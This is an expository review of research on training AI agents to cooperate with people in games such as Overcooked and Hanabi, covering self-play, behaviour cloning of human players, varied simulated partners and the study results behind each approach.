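# Human-like models for cooperation between people and AI systems

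## Why an agent that plays well with itself can fail with people

Human-AI cooperation is the study of how AI systems can work with people towards a shared goal, for instance as teammates in a game, conversation partners or drivers on the same road. Much of it uses games, which have fixed rules and a score that shows how well a team did.

Agents that reach near-perfect scores with copies of themselves often do badly with a human partner. To address this, researchers have often proposed building the AI system on a model of how people act, how they reason or what they want. They have imitated recorded human play, penalised agents for straying from it, inferred people's preferences, copied human limits such as slow reactions, and predicted how people will respond to the AI. Other researchers consider human data unnecessary for solving this problem, and expect an agent that trains with enough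 different partners or tasks to cope with people as well.

### Basic terms

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always pull lever 3" and "pull each lever with probability 1/10" are both policies. The reward is the number each player receives from the game, here 1 or 0. Because both players receive the same reward, this is a common-payoff game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* calls such settings fully cooperative and distinguishes them from fully competitive ones, such as chess, and from mixed-motive ones, where interests only partly overlap. A buyer and a seller who both want a deal but disagree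 about the price are in a mixed-motive setting.

In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. In the lever game, the copies soon settle on one lever, say lever 3, and score 1 every time. They have formed a convention, like driving on the left. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so two robots from different runs crash half the time.

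A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner or set of partners. If a partner always pulls lever 7, the best response is to pull lever 7 too. Self-play produces an agent that responds well to its own copy, but not necessarily to anyone else. Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate this by cutting the payoff of one lever to 0.9 and leaving the other nine at 1. An agent trained by self-play never chooses the 0.9 lever, because it and its copy can earn 1 by settling on one of the others. But two agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. Two strangers who both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out will score 0.9.

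A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. A commuter might give 10 to arriving on time, 7 to arriving ten minutes late and 0 to missing the train. A person's utility function may not match the reward of the game, because some players would rather have a quick game than a high score.

### Human mistakes in competition and in cooperation

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. The two-player versions of these games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player gains by changing policy alone. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, point out that these equilibria are interchangeable: a player can use its policy from any of them and be guaranteed the same minimum result. Odd habits learned in self-play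 therefore do little harm. When players share a reward, that guarantee disappears, and the value of a policy depends on what the teammates do.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small game trees. In each, the AI goes left or right, then the person goes left or right, and the game ends. Suppose both trees have the same four endings, in which the AI scores 1 or 8 if it went left and 3 or 7 if it went right.

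In the competitive tree, the person tries to keep the AI's payoff down. A careful opponent would choose the ending worth 1 if the AI goes left and the ending worth 3 if it goes right, so the AI goes right and expects 3. If the person slips, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want the highest payoff. An AI that assumes a flawless partner goes left and expects 8. If the person slips, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

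Let *p* be the chance that the person makes a mistake, and suppose it is the same on both branches. Each branch is then worth the following on average.

| | AI goes left | AI goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive game | 1 + 7*p* | 3 + 4*p* |
| Cooperative game | 8 − 7*p* | 7 − 4*p* |

In the competitive row, the person's mistakes can only raise the AI's payoff. An AI that ignores them and goes right still averages at least 3, though one that accounts for them could gain more by going left when *p* is above two thirds. In the cooperative row, mistakes always lower the payoff, and the AI should go right once *p* exceeds 1/3, the point where 8 − 7*p* = 7 − 4*p*. If the person slips half the time, for example, going left is worth 4.5 and going right is worth 5.

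When the person's error rate *p* is below one third, the AI that assumes a perfect partner expects too high a score but still makes the correct choice, so a better model of the person would not raise the score. The threshold also changes if people err more in some situations than in others. If the person never errs after the AI goes right, going right always scores 7, and it becomes the better choice once *p* after going left exceeds one seventh. A single error rate for people in general may therefore be of little use to the AI, which needs to know in which situations they err.

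A partner's "mistake" can also be sensible play under a different convention. The AI loses just as much when a skilled partner follows another plan as when a partner plays badly.

Mixed teams of people and AI agents trained by self-play and similar methods have performed well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which appears to be evidence that such agents can cooperate with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from the agents' individual skill rather than from coordination. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The possibility is a reason to study cooperation in games that one strong player cannot win for the team.

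### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two such games recur in this literature. The first is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built for research. Two players each steer a cook around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20, and the team tries to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion or put it on a counter.

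The difficulty depends on the kitchen's layout, and Carroll and colleagues designed five. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which way to go around. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they must pass things to each other. In Counter Circuit, handing onions across a counter works better than walking them around it, but is a less obvious plan. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soups.

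One situation in Asymmetric Advantages resembles the cooperative tree. A soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the AI delivers the soup, but the person is near the dishes and seems about to fetch one. An AI that assumes optimal play will expect the person to turn round, so it will keep heading for its own supply of dishes. Both cooks then go after the same soup while the other pot stays unfilled. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments on these layouts, agents trained with an imitation of human players generally scored higher with real people than self-play agents did.

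Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, and it is difficult because players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team has to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. The team starts with eight hint tokens and uses one for each hint. It regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit, and the game ends when all three are gone. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

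Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, but many researchers let it keep the points it had. This difference in scoring matters a lot when agents and people misread each other and often run out of lives.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify every card it wants to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content, and even beginners do this in their first game. If a partner spends a scarce token to point out a single red card, for example, the partner probably means that the card is playable now.

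Self-play agents also give hints extra meanings, which can be arbitrary. Foerster, Song and colleagues, in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), trained an agent that averaged 24.17 points with itself. Its hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next more than 80% of the time. This convention is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. The researchers estimated that about 40% of the information the agents exchanged came from such conventions. A person who hears "red" will naturally look at the red cards, which may not include the newest one.

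Such codes also differ from one training run to the next. Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured this with cross-play, a test that pairs agents trained separately. Agents trained by one leading method averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

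Hu, Lerer and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with a self-play agent that averaged 23.99 with itself. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended because the team had lost all its lives. The same players averaged 15.75 with an agent whose training discouraged arbitrary conventions. The sample is small, with one game per person and agent, but the gap between 23.99 and 9.15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The players knew the game but were not experts, which may explain part of the gap. The self-play agent also averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so an agent can play well with other agents and still play poorly with people.

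Because sessions with people are slow and costly, many studies test agents with a human proxy, a model trained to stand in for a person. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides human proxies for Hanabi as a common benchmark. It first trains them by behaviour cloning, which means learning from recorded human play to predict a person's action in each situation. It then improves them with reinforcement learning while keeping them close to human behaviour.

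### Four meanings of "human-like"

When researchers call an AI system human-like, they may be making any of four claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the system predicts people well. Such a system contains a partner model, which predicts how the person it works with will act, and the direct evidence for the claim is the model's accuracy on human play it has not seen. Hu, Lerer and colleagues note that cooperation would reduce to finding a best response if these predictions were perfect, but actual models are not that accurate. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn that a model trained to copy people may play worse than they do, and that its training does not determine how it should react to unfamiliar moves. An agent trained with such a model can learn tricks that work on the model but confuse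 real players. Testing the model's accuracy on recorded games will not reveal this problem, because the recordings do not contain the unfamiliar moves.

Acting as people do is different from predicting what they will do, and the two sometimes conflict. If the person in the kitchen always fetches the dishes, an agent that predicts this will fill the pots, whereas a faithful imitator will also head for the dishes. The argument for human-like action is that people can follow and anticipate it. Evidence that an agent acts this way comes from how often its moves match those a person would make and whether partners understand them. An agent that imitates recorded human play also learns the players' errors.

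A third ability is knowing what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded by the human's reward function, which the robot has to learn. High scores in Overcooked or Hanabi are little evidence of this ability, because the designers tell the agent in advance what counts as success. A better test is whether the system's estimate of a person's utility function predicts what that person would choose in a new situation. Behaviour alone is an imperfect guide to what people want, since a Hanabi player who loses a life did not want to lose it. Knowing people's goals can still help predict what they do. The method in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) treats people as pursuing a goal imperfectly and adjusts to each person's systematic deviations during play. It predicted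 human behaviour about as well as imitation did, from far less data.

Finally, a system may share human limits or human ways of reasoning and learning. The standard Hanabi software, for example, keeps a list for the agent of everything earlier hints revealed, while a person has to remember it. To show that this difference matters, researchers would have to impose the human limit on the agent and check whether it then works better with people. Reasoning that resembles a person's does not guarantee better coordination. In "k-level" reasoning, each player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what the others will do. This method had reproduced human decisions in simpler games, but when Hu, Lerer and colleagues tried to adapt it, their agents coordinated poorly in cross-play at Hanabi. Hu, Wu and colleagues reported that later versions performed strongly, but with a human proxy as the partner.

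## Training an agent against an imitation of human play

Self-play agents fail with people partly because they never practise with them. They can rarely practise with real people, since an agent may need several million time steps to learn a single kitchen in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate recorded human play and let the agent practise with that model.

### Cloning the players

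Their method starts with behaviour cloning. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them cooking in pairs for about 1,200 time steps. They discarded games that ended early or had very low scores, roughly below what one person could earn alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, with the fewest in Forced Coordination.

The resulting policy, called a clone and written π, gives each of the six possible actions a probability. Training adjusts the clone to lower its cross-entropy loss on the recorded moves:

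*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of recorded moves, *s*ᵢ is the situation before move *i*, and *a*ᵢ is what the person did. A move adds 0.22 to the sum if the clone gave the person's action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave that action a probability of 0.1. A clone that gave all six actions equal probability would have an average loss of 1.79. The formula scores each move separately and does not include the number of soups the clone would deliver.

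A dozen or so games are very little data for a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues gave it 64 hand-picked features instead of showing it the whole kitchen. These included the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest empty pot. They also tried a more elaborate imitation method, but the clones played better in preliminary experiments.

For each kitchen, the researchers divided the recordings at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. The agent practised with one clone. The other served as the human proxy, and the agent played with it only in the test.

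### Practising with the clone

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to more reward. Carroll and colleagues placed the clone in the kitchen as the second cook and did not let it learn any further. For the agent, the partner is then part of the environment, much like the cooking time of the soup. If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, the chance that situation *s*′ follows is

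*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

The sum is over the clone's possible actions *b*, and *T*, the rules of the game, gives the probability of *s*′ once both cooks have acted. This turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem that standard algorithms can handle. The agent learns a best response to the clone instead of copying its moves.

In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start learned badly. The clone could already deliver soups and both cooks share the reward, so the agent learned to leave the work to the clone. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 time steps. The share of self-play then fell steadily, and from 3 million steps onward the agent played only with the clone. Forced Coordination did not need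 this gradual shift, because neither cook can earn a reward alone there.

### Results with a simulated partner

Carroll and colleagues first paired each agent with the human proxy for games of 400 time steps. They trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training. For the latter, they had three agents practise with one another and regularly replaced the weakest with a slightly altered copy of the best. They also trained a "gold standard" agent with the human proxy itself, to find out how much a perfect model of the partner would help.

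| Agent | Partner during training | Result with the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Far below its score with itself, and often no better than the clone |
| Population-based training | Two other learning agents | Similar to self-play |
| Clone | None (it imitates recordings) | Mostly between self-play and the clone-trained agent |
| Clone-trained agent | The training clone | Better than self-play and population-based training, but usually short of the gold standard |
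| Gold standard | The human proxy | Generally the highest |

Even the gold standard agent scored lower with the proxy than self-play agents scored with themselves, because a slow partner limits what any team can achieve. The proxy's weak play therefore explains part of the drop in self-play agents' scores when they are paired with it. The rest of the drop, which is the gap between their scores and the gold standard agent's, comes from their failure to coordinate with their partner.

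This test favours the clone-trained agent because the human proxy learned by the same method as the training clone, in the same kitchen, from people recruited in the same way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone probably resembles the proxy more than it resembles a real person.

### Results with people

Sixty people, also recruited on Mechanical Turk, then took part in a between-subjects study. Each person played in all five kitchens with either the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the clone-trained agent.

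The type of agent significantly affected the score (*F*(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < .01). The *F* statistic compares the differences between the groups with the variation within them, and *p* is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the agents were equally good. The clone-trained agent did better than the agents trained by self-play (*p* = .01) and population-based training (*p* < .01). It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the other two kitchens. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

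The clone-trained agent's lead over self-play depends on which games the analysis includes. After looking through the data, the researchers removed 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many others the person made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the clone-trained agent still beat population-based training, but its lead over self-play was not significant at the .05 level (*p* = .06). It is reasonable to exclude people who are not trying to cooperate, but a deployed system would encounter them too. With about 20 people per agent, the study provides fairly good evidence of an advantage over self-play but little information about its size.

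Because people did not play with the clone itself, the evidence that reinforcement learning improves on plain imitation comes mainly from the simulations. Carroll and colleagues add the indirect argument that an imitator rarely outperforms the people it imitates, while the clone-trained agent sometimes did.

Observations of play suggest why the clone-trained agent did better with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent took the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. The clones also predicted people's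 moves in the study much better than the self-play agents did.

People also adapted, which probably helped the self-play agents most. In Cramped Room, these agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone stood in the way. After a while, people learned to keep the route clear. The human proxy cannot learn this way, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller with people than in simulation.

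Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the clone helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more varied situations. This idea later became the basis of a rival approach.

### Where the clone breaks down

The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance when two kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three time steps in the same position. The underlying problem is that a clone learns only from situations that came up in human play. One odd move can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the next move is more likely to be odd too. Reinforcement learning may draw the agent towards these situations if they earn reward.

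The quality of the clones also varied between kitchens. In the first three, most clones scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the clone-trained agent did less well with people there. This is plausible, but five kitchens are too few to confirm it, and these two also demand more planning between the players.

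An experiment with planning shows that a wrong model of the partner can be worse than none. A planning agent chooses its moves by searching ahead through the game instead of learning them by trial and error. Carroll and colleagues tried this in only two kitchens because it takes a lot of computation. One planner, which had no human model, computed the best joint plan for both cooks, made the first move, and computed a new plan after seeing what its partner did. A second planner assumed its partner would act exactly like the training clone. When paired with the human proxy, the second planner did much worse than the first. A planner that used the proxy itself as its model did well.

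This failure came partly from the researchers' decision to make both the clone and the proxy always choose their most likely action, which kept the search manageable. Once the planner and the proxy fell into a loop, they often stayed in it until the end of the game. A less predictable partner would probably have broken some of these loops. Even so, the experiment shows that it is risky to plan around a model's exact predictions when the model is only roughly right.

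Finally, the clone reacts to the current state of the kitchen but does not learn its partner's habits during the game. An agent that practises only with the clone therefore gets no experience of people who adapt to its habits.

### More clones and harder tests

Average scores can hide an agent's failures in rare situations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures using "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks with an obvious right answer. In one test for Overcooked, a finished soup sits on a counter and the agent should deliver it. In another, the partner stops moving and the agent should take over the partner's work. Knott and colleagues wrote such tests for four new kitchens, and had 28 to 31 recorded games for each kitchen. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than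 65% of the tests.

They then tried to make the agents more robust by replacing the single clone with 20, which improved both the test results and the average score with partners held back for evaluation. All 20 had learned from the same recordings and differed only in the random starting state of their networks, so the gain required no new human data. The researchers would have preferred a separate clone for each person but did not have enough games from each.

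They also started practice games from positions in the human recordings. An agent that has found one good routine has little reason to explore anything else, but these starting positions forced it to deal with other situations, such as a counter full of dishes. The agents passed more tests as a result, but their average scores did not rise, and scores fell for agents that had practised with a hand-written model of a person.

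That hand-written model plans its tasks but has human-like weaknesses, such as pausing to think or taking a longer path than necessary. On tests of unusual kitchen states, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the best clones. Yet agents that practised with the hand-written model generally did no better than agents that practised with clones, and often did worse. A partner can apparently be useful for training even if it plays badly in unusual situations.

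Practising with 20 hand-written partners instead of one mostly left the results unchanged or made them worse, perhaps because the partners were too varied for the agent to learn to play with all of them. A mixture of ten clones and ten hand-written models gave the best average score, but the evaluation partners were also ten of each, and the improvement over clones alone came entirely from one kitchen.

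Knott and colleagues did not measure performance with people. In preliminary sessions, human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a very large number of participants. Their tests are useful for finding specific weaknesses, but passing more of them does not guarantee better teamwork with a real person.

### Starting the clone from competent play

A clone normally starts with random weights and acts more or less at random, so it has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people differ from perfect cooks. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) proposed starting instead from the weights of a self-play agent that already plays well, then training on human games as usual. They reasoned that people play closer to perfectly than to randomly, so making a good player more human should take less human data than teaching a random one the game.

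They tested the idea on a harder problem than Carroll and colleagues had set. A single clone had to play in any of about ten trillion kitchens, and it received the full state of the kitchen instead of hand-picked features. It learned from only 40 games, each in a different kitchen. In five new kitchens, an ordinary clone paired with itself delivered no soups. A clone that started from self-play weights and trained on the same games came much closer to the score of the player it was imitating.

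The ordinary clone, which never finished a soup, had a slightly lower cross-entropy loss (1.60) than the clone with the better start (1.70). Players of Overcooked spend about half their time waiting, because the game runs faster than they can think, and the ordinary clone had lowered its loss by predicting too much waiting. Accuracy on recorded moves is therefore a poor guide to whether a clone can play the game.

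Agents that practised with the ordinary clone did worse than self-play agents, while those that practised with the improved clones got the best scores in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. Yang and colleagues conclude that self-play is the better choice in Overcooked unless a good human model is available. This agrees with the planning experiment.

These experiments used a simulated player instead of real people. It planned its tasks sensibly but waited at random half the time, a rate the researchers had fitted to real players. Apart from these pauses, it was a nearly perfect cook, which suits a method that assumes people are close to perfect. Preliminary experiments with two other simulated players, which also made errors in choosing goals and paths, gave similar results. But people may also follow different conventions from a self-play agent, and it is unclear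 whether starting from self-play would then help as much.

### Modelling many players at once

A single clone also blends everyone in the recordings into one player. Suppose half the players go around the kitchen clockwise and half go anticlockwise. A clone without memory may choose its direction again at every step, which no real player does.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single clone with a model that can produce many different partners. The model compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers that captures the player's style, and learns to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. The researchers draw new numbers before each practice game, so the agent gets a new partner every time, and that partner keeps the same style throughout the game.

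A study with 80 people compared nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version in which players could make either onion or tomato soup and could ruin a dish with the wrong ingredient. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained against an ordinary clone outperformed the agents trained with earlier methods that used only simulated partners. This was surprising because previous studies had found that such methods could outperform training against a clone.

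Replacing the clone with the new model, trained on the same human games, improved the score in only one of the two kitchens. Liang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on many games between simulated players and then adjusting it with the few human games they had. They drew the agent's practice partners mainly from the range of styles found in the human games. The resulting agent scored 60% more than the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43% more in the harder kitchen. A small set of human recordings may therefore be most useful for choosing which simulated partners an agent should practise with.

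### Cloned partners in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to train agents against clones, and results in Hanabi show how much the amount of human data can matter. In the two-player version of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, an agent trained with a clone that had learned from 1,858 games averaged 19.41 points with the human proxies, while an agent that used no human data averaged 21.04. When the researchers built the clone from their full collection of 101,096 games, the clone-trained agent averaged 22.59.

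That lead may overstate how much the extra data helps in play with real people. The human proxies began as clones trained on the same full collection, so the agent that scored 22.59 points had trained with a partner very similar to those it was tested with.

The clones remained fragile even with this much data. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, and the three-player clones, which had learned from 46,525 games, did so in at least 66%. A fragile clone can still be a useful practice partner. With the human proxies, a clone trained on the small two-player dataset averaged only 2.12 points, while the agent that had practised with such a clone averaged 19.41. The agent played well with these human-like partners without playing like a human itself, and it was far worse than the clone at predicting human moves, with a cross-entropy loss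 of 10.82 against 0.86.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more realistic models of people make better training partners for robots. The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained a robot policy with each model, then tested each policy with a full set of models fitted to separate recordings. The usual measures of realism did not reliably identify the model that produced the best robot policy.

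Some of those measures also failed to detect obvious faults. A simple clone of human drivers matched the recorded speeds, accelerations and distances between cars more closely than any of the other seven models, yet it had a crash rate of 63%. Three models based on traffic rules almost never crashed. Jiang and colleagues also found that a robot sometimes did better if it had trained with a different model from the one it faced in the test. If the same is true in Overcooked, the "gold standard" agent, which trained with its test partner, may not have the highest score an agent could reach. Jiang and colleagues tested only with simulated people, so their results do not show which model would best prepare a robot for real people.

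Recent Overcooked research often uses clones as test partners instead of training partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent that trained with 16 varied self-play partners and was evaluated with a clone. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also trained their agent without human data, using varied partners and kitchens, and tested it with clones and with 73 people. In driving research, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses policies cloned from as little as 30 minutes of human driving to keep an agent's own driving close to human driving.

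However, clones can be misleading test partners. Liang and colleagues did not use a clone to evaluate agents that had trained with clones, because such agents can easily score well in ways that do not carry over to people. The reliable comparison is with human players, but Zhang and colleagues did not include a clone-trained agent in the human-player part of their study. Their study therefore does not show how Carroll and colleagues' method would compare with the newest agents with human partners.

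## Replacing human data with varied partners and tasks

If Carroll and colleagues' clone helped mainly because its erratic play was varied, simulated partners with enough variety should work just as well, and nobody would have to record human games. Carroll and colleagues also guessed that self-play might work better if the agent trained in many kitchens instead of one.

Later researchers tested both ideas, usually aiming for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with a partner it never encountered in training, without practicing together first.

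### Partners with different habits and skills

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked. The agents differed only in the random starting state of their networks, but because they trained separately, they could settle on different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen.

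The researchers kept three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before training, which acted more or less at random, one from when the agent earned half its final reward, and one from the end of training. This gave them 96 partners with various habits and levels of skill. The earlier versions required no extra training, since training the final version produces them anyway.

A new agent then practised with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. If *J*(π, πᵢ) is the average reward that policy π earns with partner *i*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

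(1/96) Σ *J*(π, πᵢ)

This is a best response to the whole pool. The agent also has a memory of the game so far, so it can play differently with a partner that seems slow than with one that seems expert.

The agent and a human proxy made an average of 10.6 deliveries per game across the five standard kitchens. When Strouse and colleagues removed the earlier checkpoints from training and kept only the 32 fully trained partners, the average fell to 4.7. The same change reduced the average with randomly acting partners from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the size and memory of the training partners' networks helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing, raising the average with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0.

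The number of agents in the pool mattered less than the range of skill. When trained with only four self-play agents, or 12 partners in all, the method averaged 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, far more than when trained with 32 expert partners. The gains levelled off at about 32 agents.

These results support the variety explanation, but they also weaken the contrast with human data. Half-trained agents, like people, are slow and make mistakes. Strouse and colleagues observed that people spend much of the game standing still. An agent rarely sees this in self-play, but it does when it practises with a clone or with weak partners. The pool may therefore have helped because part of it happened to resemble human play.

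### Fictitious Co-Play with people

In the study with people, 114 participants recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent or an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together (*p* < .001 for each). The version without earlier checkpoints again did much worse.

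People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the clone-trained agent (*p* = .047). Their preferences did not depend only on the score, since they liked the clone-trained agent better than the one from the population of 32 even though the two delivered similar numbers of soups.

An analysis of the recorded games suggests why the Fictitious Co-Play agent did well. In four of the five kitchens it spent more time moving than the other agents, probably because it and its partner blocked each other less. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around other players, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

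The clone-trained agent in this study relied on little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and split the data evenly between the practice partner and the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen to split the same way. Strouse and colleagues describe their clones' performance as comparable, but a clone can score well without capturing how much people differ. The study shows that varied simulated partners can beat a clone built from very few games, but not how they would compare with a better human model.

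Strouse and colleagues note that a game with many more strategies might require an unrealistically large pool of simulated partners. Adding partners would also not account for preferences that people may have but the official reward leaves out, because all the partners were trained on that reward.

### Partners that cannot work together

Agents that start from different random states may still learn the same convention, so some researchers reward the partners for differing. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), for example, favours a pool whose members take a wide range of actions. But different actions may add little useful variety, because two cooks can take different routes to the same pot and still divide the work in the same way.

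Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, measured difference by whether partners can work together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one after another. Each new partner should score highly with a copy of itself but badly with σ, the existing partner it gets on with best. Training lowers the loss

*L* = −*J*(π, π) + α *J*(π, σ) − β *J*ₘ(π, σ)

The first term rewards good self-play, and the second penalises good cross-play. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

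Without the third term, a new partner can get the low cross-play score that the loss rewards while cooking exactly as the existing partner does. For example, it might begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place and checking whether its teammate picks it up. A copy of itself will pick up the plate, and the two then cook normally. If the teammate ignores the plate, the new partner deliberately ruins the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes.

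They prevent this with "mixed-play", which supplies the term *J*ₘ. A game starts with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play at a moment the agent cannot predict. Only the rewards after the switch count. The agent can no longer conclude from an ignored plate that its teammate is a stranger, so sabotage would reduce its own reward.

The researchers tested this in a small game where two players move along a line and try to land on the same spot. A player stepped off the line and ended the game in 16% of cross-play games without mixed-play, and in none with it. But when the researchers gave mixed-play too much weight, the new partner copied the old convention in 24% of games.

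Researchers trained one Overcooked agent to handle a set of eight CoMeDi conventions and tested it with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout. The agent scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People scored 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly but significantly less than with the CoMeDi agent (*p* = .045). The main comparison did not include Fictitious Co-Play or an agent trained with a model cloned from human play.

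Sarkar and colleagues also compared people's games with the eight conventions and found that 20 of the 25 players most resembled the ordinary self-play convention, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No player followed a single convention throughout. An agent that has learned the most common human convention therefore still needs to cope when people depart from it.

CoMeDi can also miss strategies that people use. In Liang and colleagues' study of nine agents, it averaged 57 points in Counter Circuit but only 27 in the harder kitchen with onion and tomato soup, the lowest of any agent there. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin a dish beyond repair, and mixed-play discourages partners that could cause this. The pool therefore had no partners that used tomatoes, so the agent never learned to work with people who did.

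### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues' other guess was that the kitchens should vary. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested it with an agent that only ever played with a copy of itself, but in a new environment each time. The two approaches can be written side by side, with *S* as the average score for an agent π, a partner and an environment *m*:

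Varied partners: maximise the average of *S*(π, πᵢ, *m*) over partners πᵢ, with *m* fixed

Varied environments: maximise the average of *S*(π, π, *m*) over environments *m*

The second approach may help with new partners because an agent trained in a single kitchen can memorise a series of movements that works only there and only with its copy. When the pots and counters keep moving, it has to learn how cooking works and general habits such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Those habits should be useful with other partners too.

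Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two players must go to different green squares. Self-play agents from different training runs failed when paired, even on the grid they had trained on. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better on that grid but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained across many grids earned 0.93 of the maximum reward with new partners on a grid they had never seen. A player that always responded perfectly would have earned about 0.96.

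For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, ingredients, dishes and serving areas at random. They tested the agent on the five standard kitchens, which they had kept out of training. The agent had already trained within the same walls, so only the arrangement of the objects was new to it.

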